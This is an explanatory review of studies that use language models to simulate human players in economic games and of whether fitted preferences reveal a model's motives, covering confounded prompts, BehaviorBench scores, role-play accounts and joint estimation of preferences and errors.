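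These results are compatible with Manning and Horton's. Both teams found that a model with no persona, or with only a demographic one, plays the 11–20 game unlike people. It begins to play like people when a researcher supplies a theory of how people reason and uses human data to decide how common each kind of reasoning is. Much of the predictive power therefore comes from the theory and the data, and the model works out what each kind of player would do under new rules.

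### Prompts that change more than intended

Researchers often want to predict what people will do if one thing changes, such as the price of a product or the return on a public good. In a human experiment, random assignment keeps everything else the same on average. Gui and Toubia (2023) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that random assignment can fail to do this with simulated people, because the model fills in their history and surroundings.

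One study used shopping rather than games. It asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal one, and it also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. The survey respondents bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more as the price first rose and then less, which isn't plausible for groceries.

To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products. That is a sensible inference, because a can of cola that costs more than usual is often sold in an expensive shop. But it means the simulation compared different shops as well as different prices, a problem statisticians call confounding. The same could happen in an economic game if the model treated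 players as richer when the sum of money was larger.

Stating the missing details in the prompt can also make simulated choices less realistic. When the prompt gave the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers rarely pay such close attention to prices. Adding details about the customer, such as age, income and attitude to spending, made predictions more accurate up to a point and then less accurate.

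Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was chosen at random. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 53 percentage points to 40 and helped every other model they tried. Training the model on human answers to the survey cut the error to 13 points for products it hadn't seen, or 11 when its prompts also described the experiment.

But the comparison is also confounded, because the new prompt changes the model's role. The original prompt begins "You, AI, are a customer", while the new one begins "You, AI, are an expert in predicting customer behavior". The improvement may therefore come partly from asking the model to predict a customer's behavior rather than act as a customer.

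### Adding steps until the simulation fits

Cooperation in groups is harder to simulate, because people respond to one another. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to reproduce two well-known human studies with GPT-4o. They started with a simple simulated player and kept adding questions for it to answer before each decision, until the results resembled the human ones.

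In the study of punishment, a bystander sees someone refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to take $6 from that person. Another player, who knows what the bystander did, then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. Without personas, every simulated bystander paid to punish, but some didn't when given personas with a background and a personality. The other player still trusted punishers no more than non-punishers until Cross and colleagues added a question about what kind of person the bystander was.

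| | People: average (spread) | GPT-4o: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Share entrusted to punishers | 62% (37) | 50% (13) |
| Share entrusted to non-punishers | 45% (38) | 41% (16) |
| Share returned by punishers | 45% (22) | 55% (9) |
| Share returned by non-punishers | 37% (26) | 45% (11) |

The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points. Punishers were more trusted and more trustworthy in both the simulation and the human study. But the simulated players' choices varied less than half as much as people's. Many people entrust everything or nothing, while most of GPT-4o's players entrusted fairly close to half.

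The other study compared a basic public-goods game with one in which players could gossip about one another and one in which they could also vote to exclude someone. The same simulated players reproduced three of six human findings. They contributed more in both versions with gossip than in the basic game, and their contributions rose over time when exclusion was possible. Unlike people, they didn't contribute less and less in the basic game or with gossip alone, and they didn't contribute significantly more when exclusion was possible than with gossip alone.

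Cross and colleagues then added the question "What's the best strategy for maximizing your long-term earnings in this game?" This fixed two of the three failures. A question about the player's emotions didn't, and it reversed the order of the gossip and exclusion conditions. They conclude that strategic reasoning is critical. However, asking players how to maximise their earnings points them towards free-riding when nothing punishes it, so the question partly supplies the missing result. They also chose the question because the simulation had failed to match the human data, so the improved match isn't a successful prediction.

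Cross and colleagues report two new predictions that they haven't tested with people. Punishment should fall from 65% to 49% when nobody will find out about it, and a discussion before each round should raise contributions.

### Averages, variety and individuals

Huang and colleagues' BehaviorBench compares 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (both released in July 2026), with records of human play from the classroom platform that Mei and colleagues used. In its simplest task, the model gets only the rules, with no persona, and makes a first move. The score is the average distance that the model's answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match the distribution of human answers. Chance variation among people would give a score of about 2.

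A small Llama model trained further on social-science data had the best score, 16.3 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.3 and Claude Opus 5 scored 26.7. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models scored exactly 25.8, which suggests they all gave the same answer every time, almost certainly an even split. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three Claude models scored 57 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43. When people split 57 to 43 between the two moves, a model that always makes one move scores 57 and a model that always makes the other scores 43.

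A model can get the average right without reproducing this variety. If half of the dictators give nothing and half give everything, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone gives half. A researcher who looked only at averages could not tell these two populations apart. Across BehaviorBench's tasks, Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but showed only 53% of the human standard deviation, while the other leading general-purpose models showed 54% to 70%. This lack of variety matters for any question about a minority, such as how many free-riders it takes for cooperation to collapse.

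A simulation could match the variety in how people play, including the number who are generous, and still be wrong about which people those are. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers trained on psychology experiments, showed 93% of the human standard deviation and ranked second on distributions, but 18th out of 20 on individual predictions.

All the models have trouble predicting individuals. In one task, the models were given a person's choices in other games and had to predict that person's first move in a new one. In the dictator game, the commercial models were off by 19 to 25 points on average, not much better than the error of about 26 from always answering 50. Demographic information also helped only to a limited extent. Given a person's age, gender and race, the best model correctly predicted their answer to a personality question 32% of the time, with five possible answers.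 Given the person's other 49 answers, the best model was correct 49% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also asked each model directly for the distribution of human choices. The table shows the scores for first moves in the games; lower scores are better.

| Model | Playing the game repeatedly | Describing how people play |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
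| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The general-purpose models can describe how people vary far better than they can act it out, which fits Gui and Toubia's result with the "expert" prompt. A researcher who only wants to know how a population will play a familiar game may get a better answer by asking the model to predict it than by having the model play. Published results in the training data probably help with these classic games, so the advantage may be smaller in new ones.

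### What the weights do and don't measure

Accurate predictions also don't show why people behave as they do. In the Barc2 game, 52% of people chose Left. A population of 52% selfish and 48% total-payoff players would match that exactly, but so would one with fair players in place of the selfish ones, because both types choose Left. In Berk15, selfish and fair players choose differently, so the two populations would behave quite differently. Fitting several games at once rules out some explanations, but usually not all of them.

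A simulation can predict what people do and still be wrong about what would change their behaviour. Gui and Toubia cite a study of 70 American experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones (0.85) but were systematically too large. They also cite a study in which simulations predicted individual answers well across 11 behavioural-economics experiments but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects.

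The weights are even weaker evidence about the model. GPT-4o's 53% weight on the selfish persona doesn't mean that GPT-4o is about half selfish. Horton and colleagues' fitted weights for that persona were between 51% and 56% in all four models, although Llama-3-70B had played more selfishly than the others without a persona. The weights are similar because Horton and colleagues fitted them to the same people, using models that all follow the personas closely. With more generous human subjects, the selfish weight would have been lower for the same models.

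## What can a model's choices reveal about its motivation?

A choice shows only what a model did with one prompt. To find out why, researchers have to change the prompt in a way that would alter the choice under one explanation but not another. This can rule out some explanations, but it rarely settles whether the model wants anything, because a system that wants something and a system that only imitates wanting can make the same choices.

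### Six explanations for one generous choice

Suppose a model plays the dictator in Barc2, one of Charness and Rabin's games, and picks Right. It gets 375 points and the other player gets 750, although both could have had 400. The model may prefer a larger total. It could also be playing a generous character, obeying an instruction to help others, or recalling a text about this game. It may have guessed that the experimenter wants generosity. Or it may have misread the rules. A selfish player who mistakes the other player's payoff for its own also picks Right, because 750 is more than 400.

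| Explanation | Change to the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for a larger total | Right now pays 300 and 450 | Switches to Left, since 750 is less than 800 |
| Mistaking the second number for its own payoff | Right now pays 300 and 450 | Stays with Right, since 450 is more than 400 |
| Playing a generous character | The player becomes a ruthless trader | Switches to Left |
| Obeying an instruction to help | Delete the instruction | Loses its reason to pick Right |
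| Recalling a known study | New payoffs and names, same structure | Generosity fades or becomes erratic |
| Guessing what the experimenter wants | Different stated purpose, same rules | Choice follows the stated purpose |

Several of these changes are relevant to more than one explanation. "Ruthless trader" is a new character, but it also works as an instruction and hints at what the experimenter expects. One way to tell a character from an instruction is to test how widely the behaviour appears in other situations. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice is hungry, likes apples, and has an apple and a banana in front of her. She will probably eat the banana if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, or if she believes that eating apples is forbidden.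 Bob's request concerns only this apple, while the ban would affect what she does in many other situations.

An instruction to pick the larger total resembles Bob's request. A generous character should also forgive a late payment or be patient with a stranger, even if the prompt mentions neither. Researchers can therefore test whether a model has taken on such a character by giving it a situation the instruction doesn't cover.

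The easiest explanation to check is that the model misread the game, because a researcher can ask it what each player receives under each option. It is harder to rule out that the model is acting on guesses about the experimenter, because a prompt about dividing points with an anonymous stranger looks like an experiment whatever its stated purpose.

### "It follows its role, so it has no goals of its own"

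*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can produce endlessly many characters. The model predicts how a text is likely to continue. If the text opens by describing a polite assistant, the model plays that part because the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on this view the simulator has none, so it isn't using the characters to pursue a hidden aim.

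"Role play with large language models" uses the game of 20 questions to show that a chatbot can give consistent answers without having settled on an object. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only has to keep each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

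The same test could be useful for motives. A researcher could keep the model's choice in the prompt and ask for the reason many times. If the model cites fairness in one answer and fear of rejection in the next, it probably made up the reasons after choosing. (The test works best on models that answer directly. One that writes out its reasoning first can record an object, or a reason, before it answers.)

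The argument from role-following to a lack of goals has three premises:

1. The model's choices change when its assigned role changes.
2. If they do, the goals behind those choices belong to the role.
3. The model has no other goals.

The evidence for the first premise is good, but roles don't fully determine a model's choices. The five models in Cobben and colleagues' study cooperated at very different rates in the same roles, so something besides the role affected each model's choices, whether or not it counts as a goal.

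The second premise is plausible for a persona such as "You only care about your own payoff", but it gives the conclusion little support. A lawyer takes on new goals with each client she negotiates for, but she also has goals of her own, including getting paid. Following a role is therefore compatible with having other goals, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise.

Experiments with personas can't establish that premise. Shanahan and colleagues support it by describing how text prediction works, and they limit their discussion to base models, which have had no post-training. They write that it is unclear how further training affects their account, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters "may start to break down". Nearly all the models in these economic games have had such training.

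Some philosophers would also reject the distinction between playing a role and having a goal. Dispositionalists hold that having beliefs and desires means being disposed to act as they would lead one to act. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that it means behaving in ways that are rational given those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies both views to simulated characters that Park and colleagues built from a language model and a store of memories. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The characters also considered their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, which some philosophers consider part of what desires do.

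If these views are right, the character that plans the party may really want to hold it, even though a programmer wrote the goal into its description. The desire would belong to the whole agent, including its prompt and memories, and not to the underlying network, which could just as well run a character who hates parties. The agent could therefore have goals even if the network has none. The case for attributing a desire to a persona in a one-shot game is much weaker, because a dispositionalist has to consider everything an agent is disposed to do, and the game shows only one choice.

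### "It maximises payoffs, so it is a payoff maximiser"

The opposite argument starts from models that choose the highest stated payoff, as many do when the prompt contains only numbers:

1. The model chose the action with the highest stated payoff.
2. It would do the same if the wording, the payoffs or the instructions changed.
3. The best explanation is that it values payoffs.

The second premise often fails even where the first holds. In the environmental policy game, Qwen-32B barely changed its choices when the payoffs changed. In Han and colleagues' game, merely rescaling the penalties changed how often models cooperated.

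The third premise is doubtful even for a model that passes such tests. Leibo and colleagues imagine a text that begins "The goal of game G is to maximize r" and later asks what a player does next. A good enough text predictor will continue with the action that maximises *r*, perhaps after some lines of reasoning, because that is how such a text would continue. The goal comes from the text, so if the first line said "minimize", the same network would choose the action that minimises *r*. "Payoff maximiser" therefore fairly describes the network together with its prompt, but implies little about what the network will do with a different prompt.

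### Can rules of appropriateness replace rewards?

Leibo and colleagues use this point in a theory of human decisions that builds on March and Olsen's logic of appropriateness. In the theory, people act as if they had answered three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? Leibo and colleagues implement the theory as a program that asks a language model these questions one at a time. The program includes the first two answers in the prompt for the third question, and the model's third answer is the action.

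This procedure doesn't require calculating a reward. Payoffs can still matter, because the third answer may be that a trader takes the higher price, so the theory isn't refuted if a model responds to payoffs. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and they think reward-based theories could account for all the same facts. They prefer their own theory because it is simpler, with no need to invent a reward function, and because they think it better explains where tastes come from. In their theory, someone who remembers many happy evenings of folk music concludes that he is the kind of person who likes it, whereas a reward-based theory usually takes the taste as given.

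It is debatable whether the theory without a reward function is simpler. Leibo and colleagues argue that both theories need a large network to supply common sense, so the reward function is an extra part. But that part is useful because a network flexible enough to produce any behaviour predicts nothing until someone runs it, while Charness and Rabin's formula predicts a choice from the payoffs and one or two weights.

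The theory is more plausible when the player is a language model, because pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems came from imitating human language and not from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. This is less true of reasoning models, which developers also train by rewarding correct answers. Such training might give a network a more general tendency to pursue high scores. A game whose rules mention earning points is a poor test for that tendency, because the prompt already suggests the goal.

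March and Olsen offer a more practical way to compare the two logics, which is to look at what makes people change their behaviour. People who weigh consequences change it when their incentives change, while people who follow rules of appropriateness change it when they see themselves or the situation differently. A prompt can easily alter the incentives or how it describes the role and the situation.

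March and Olsen also describe several ways in which the logics could combine. One possibility is that people use whichever logic is clearer, following their role when its demands are plain and the consequences are vague, and calculating when the consequences are plain and the role is vague. The experiments with models fit this fairly well. Explicit preferences change choices more than age or gender does, and in the policy game, roles mattered most when the payoffs were hidden. Another possibility is that people use one logic to set limits and the other to choose within them. A model might first rule out violating users' privacy and then take the most profitable option left. Using this same method in every game, it would seem to follow its role in some and its payoffs in others.

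In *Appropriateness and consequences*, Goldmann (2005) objects that the two logics overlap a great deal and that it is hard to tell whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types. They also overlap in the selfish persona, whose role is to weigh consequences.

### Can any role be rewritten as a utility function?

Any role can be rewritten as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes or actions by how much the player values them. For example, an activist who always campaigns gets a utility of 1 from campaigning and 0 from staying silent. An economist might therefore see no real contrast between following a role and maximising utility. But any behaviour can be described this way, so the description doesn't show what motivates the player.

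Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. All four players below pick Right in the Barc2 game.

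| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| The largest total | Picks the best option by its own standard |
| The smallest total | Picks the worst option by its own standard |
| Nothing | Always picks Right |
| To pick Right | Picks the best option by its own standard |

More data won't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it either, because the absurd combinations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions that they can't infer from the behaviour itself, such as that people usually pick what they think is better.

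The activist's utility of 1 for campaigning explains nothing if a researcher assigns it after seeing the choice. A utility function becomes useful when the researcher fixes it in advance and uses it to predict other choices, because an experiment could then refute it. For example, the researcher could predict how large the payoff for silence must be before the activist stops campaigning.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

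Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, fit a utility function of this testable kind to the choices of three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In their Preference-Behavior Model, the value of an outcome is

value = (*m* × [(1 − *a*) × own + *a* × other's] − *q* × |own − other's| + *e* × environment) / 10,

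where *m* + |*q*| + *e* = 1. "Own" and "other's" are the two players' total payoffs in tokens. The weight *m* measures how much the player cares about these payoffs, and *a* is the share of that weight that goes to the other player's. It works like the *w* in Charness and Rabin's formula, and runs from 0 (only the player's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the other player's does). A positive *q* means that the player dislikes a gap between the payoffs, while a negative one means that the player likes it. The last term is an environmental score, which the prompt reports separately and never adds to anyone's tokens.

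Five further parameters describe how the player chooses. One, β, sets how reliably it picks actions with a higher value. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at high β the player almost always takes the best one. The other four set how much the player discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random. The researchers then estimate all the weights and parameters together, looking for values that make the observed choices likely.

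This approach adds the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It doesn't allow β to be negative, which rules out a player who deliberately picks what it values least. It also assumes at first that the player probably plans ahead and makes few mistakes, and revises that assumption only as far as the choices require.

Planning matters because a low contribution to a public good can come from either selfishness or short-sightedness. Consider a two-round game in which each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.7 to the other player. Contributing all 10 tokens in the first round costs the player 4 and gives the partner 7. Suppose the partner responds in the second round by contributing half as much (5 tokens), which gives the player 3.5 and costs the partner 2. The table shows what contributing is worth, before dividing by 10, to three players who care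 only about payoffs.

| Player | Value of contributing 10 tokens | First-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (*a* = 0), plans ahead | −4 + 3.5 = −0.5 | Keeps everything |
| Partly altruistic (*a* = 0.25), considers one round | 0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × 7 = −1.25 | Keeps everything |
| Partly altruistic (*a* = 0.25), plans ahead | 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 5 = +0.875 | Contributes everything |

A researcher who sees a contribution of zero can't tell a selfish player who plans ahead from a short-sighted one. A partner that copies the player's whole contribution would separate the two, because the selfish player gains 3 tokens by contributing (−4 + 7), while the short-sighted player still keeps everything. Abels and colleagues therefore used partners with many different rules, including some that copied the model's last move, and told the model which rule its partner would follow.

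### Selfish in games, even-handed in one-shot choices

The models played three games of one to five rounds, with 10 new tokens in each round. In a public-goods game, contributions could help or harm the environment. In a collective-risk game, players risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept if their combined contributions were too low. In a common-pool game, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once, for 1,400 plays per model, persona and game.

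The models also received elicitation tasks, which are one-shot choices designed to measure a single preference. The 15 sets of tasks contained 220 menus in total. In some, the model divided tokens with a passive recipient, and in others it chose between tokens for itself and money for an environmental cause.

Without a persona, the elicitation tasks and the games gave very different results. All three models weighted their own and the other player's payoff about equally in the elicitation tasks (*a* near 0.5), but the estimate of *a* was close to zero in all three games. The environment also had a high weight in the elicitation tasks but a much lower weight in the games, and inequality hardly mattered in either.

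Abels and colleagues checked whether this difference affects actual choices by predicting the last round of each game from the elicitation tasks alone. Short-sightedness can't explain choices in that round, because there is nothing left to plan for. All three models still earned more for themselves in every game than the elicitation tasks predicted.

A player with a low *a* can still make choices that benefit the other player. Suppose the players in the collective-risk game are 5 tokens short of the target, and missing it has a 0.9 probability of destroying everything they have kept. A selfish player contributes 5 and keeps 5, because contributing nothing would leave only one token on average. The contribution looks cooperative and protects the other player too, but it shows no concern for them.

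The change from even-handed to selfish is a serious problem for anyone who uses elicitation tasks to predict how a model will behave as an agent. It is weaker evidence that games reveal a model's true preferences, because the games differ from the elicitation tasks in other ways. The recipients are different. A partner whose exact rule appears in the prompt looks like a computer program, and a model might reasonably care less about a program's tokens than about a person's. The environmental score in the games is in abstract units, while the elicitation tasks offer money for a cause or the retirement of pollution permits. A game with several rounds and a table of numbers also resembles an exam question more than a request to share does, so the model may be playing a different role.

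### Do the fitted preferences match the personas?

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 preference personas, each a paragraph long, that combine different priorities. One cares about its own payoff and the environment, and another wants only the largest possible gap between the players. One persona is indifferent to everything, so only the other 23 have target weights to compare with the estimates.

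Across all the weights, the correlation between instructed and estimated values was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public-goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game, compared with 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. In the games, personas that cared only about their own payoff had an average *a* of 0.05, and those that cared only about the other player's had 0.93.

A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the instructions, but they can still differ from the intended values. Personas with an intended *m* of one third had an average estimate of 0.47 in the games, and those with an intended *m* of one half had an average of 0.48. So the models followed the broad priority but barely distinguished between these two degrees of it. The personas also include many extreme cases, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

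Estimates for the persona that cares only about the environment depended heavily on the game. Its environmental weight should be 1, but the average estimate was 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.879 in the public-goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. The wording of the common-pool game could be partly responsible, because the prompt described extraction as effort on a community resource, which could sound like looking after it. But the prompt also gave the numerical effect of each choice on the environment, so a careful reader would not have made this mistake. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona, and they note that they can't tell how much the phrasing matters.

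The departures from the instructions seem to be more than noise. When the researchers fixed the weights at their instructed values and re-estimated only the five choice parameters, they predicted new choices less well than when they estimated the weights too. Some departures also recurred from game to game.

The estimates also transferred between games. Abels and colleagues used all the weights and parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another, and compared the results with a benchmark player who follows the persona's instructed weights almost perfectly. The transferred estimates usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the benchmark, with small exceptions for Qwen and Muse. They did much better on scores that use all the predicted probabilities, partly because the benchmark puts nearly all the probability on one action and so is penalized heavily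 whenever it is wrong. Estimates from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games.

This is an achievement for a formula with so few parameters. But the transfer results are averages over the 23 personas, and the model's prompt contained the same persona in both games. The instruction, or the model's particular interpretation of it, may therefore have carried over, rather than a preference that the model would have without a persona.

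### What a fitted utility function leaves open

A fitted utility function can summarise thousands of choices in a few numbers and predict new ones. If it still predicts well when the payoffs change, the choices must depend on the outcomes in roughly the way the function describes, which rules out a fixed habit or a memorised answer. This may be enough for someone who wants to predict how an agent will divide money.

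A model's choices don't identify its motive. The estimate of 0.93 for the altruistic personas shows that the models did as the prompt asked, not that they had become altruists. The estimate near zero without a persona comes from the same method, so it can't show that the models are selfish underneath. The rules of the game may have suggested the role of a competent player, just as the persona suggested the role of an altruist.

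The formula also includes only a few motives. A model that follows a rule such as "never contribute more than half", or tries to please the experimenter, will still receive values for *m*, *a*, *q* and *e*, because the method can attribute its behaviour only to the motives in the formula or to mistakes. Abels and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that there is no unique way to separate preferences from mistakes.

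Some of the remaining explanations are easy to test. The last round of a public-goods game is a menu of eleven ways to divide tokens, so a researcher could present the same menu as an elicitation task, with identical payoffs and the same recipient. If the model is selfish in the game but generous with the menu, the difference comes from the description rather than the incentives. The researcher could also tell the model that its partner is a person in one condition and a program in another, to measure how much of the selfishness depends on who receives the tokens.

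The recurring departures from instructions could come from the model itself, which should be tested separately. For example, personas with an intended *q* of −0.5, meant to favor a larger gap between the players, had an average estimate of only −0.27. The models may be biased against creating inequality, or the wording of these personas may be too weak. A researcher could write each persona in ten different ways and repeat the games with unpublished rules. If the estimates still fall short by a similar amount, the wording can't be the cause, and the model is contributing something that isn't in the persona or the payoffs. Editing the model's internal activity could then help locate its source.
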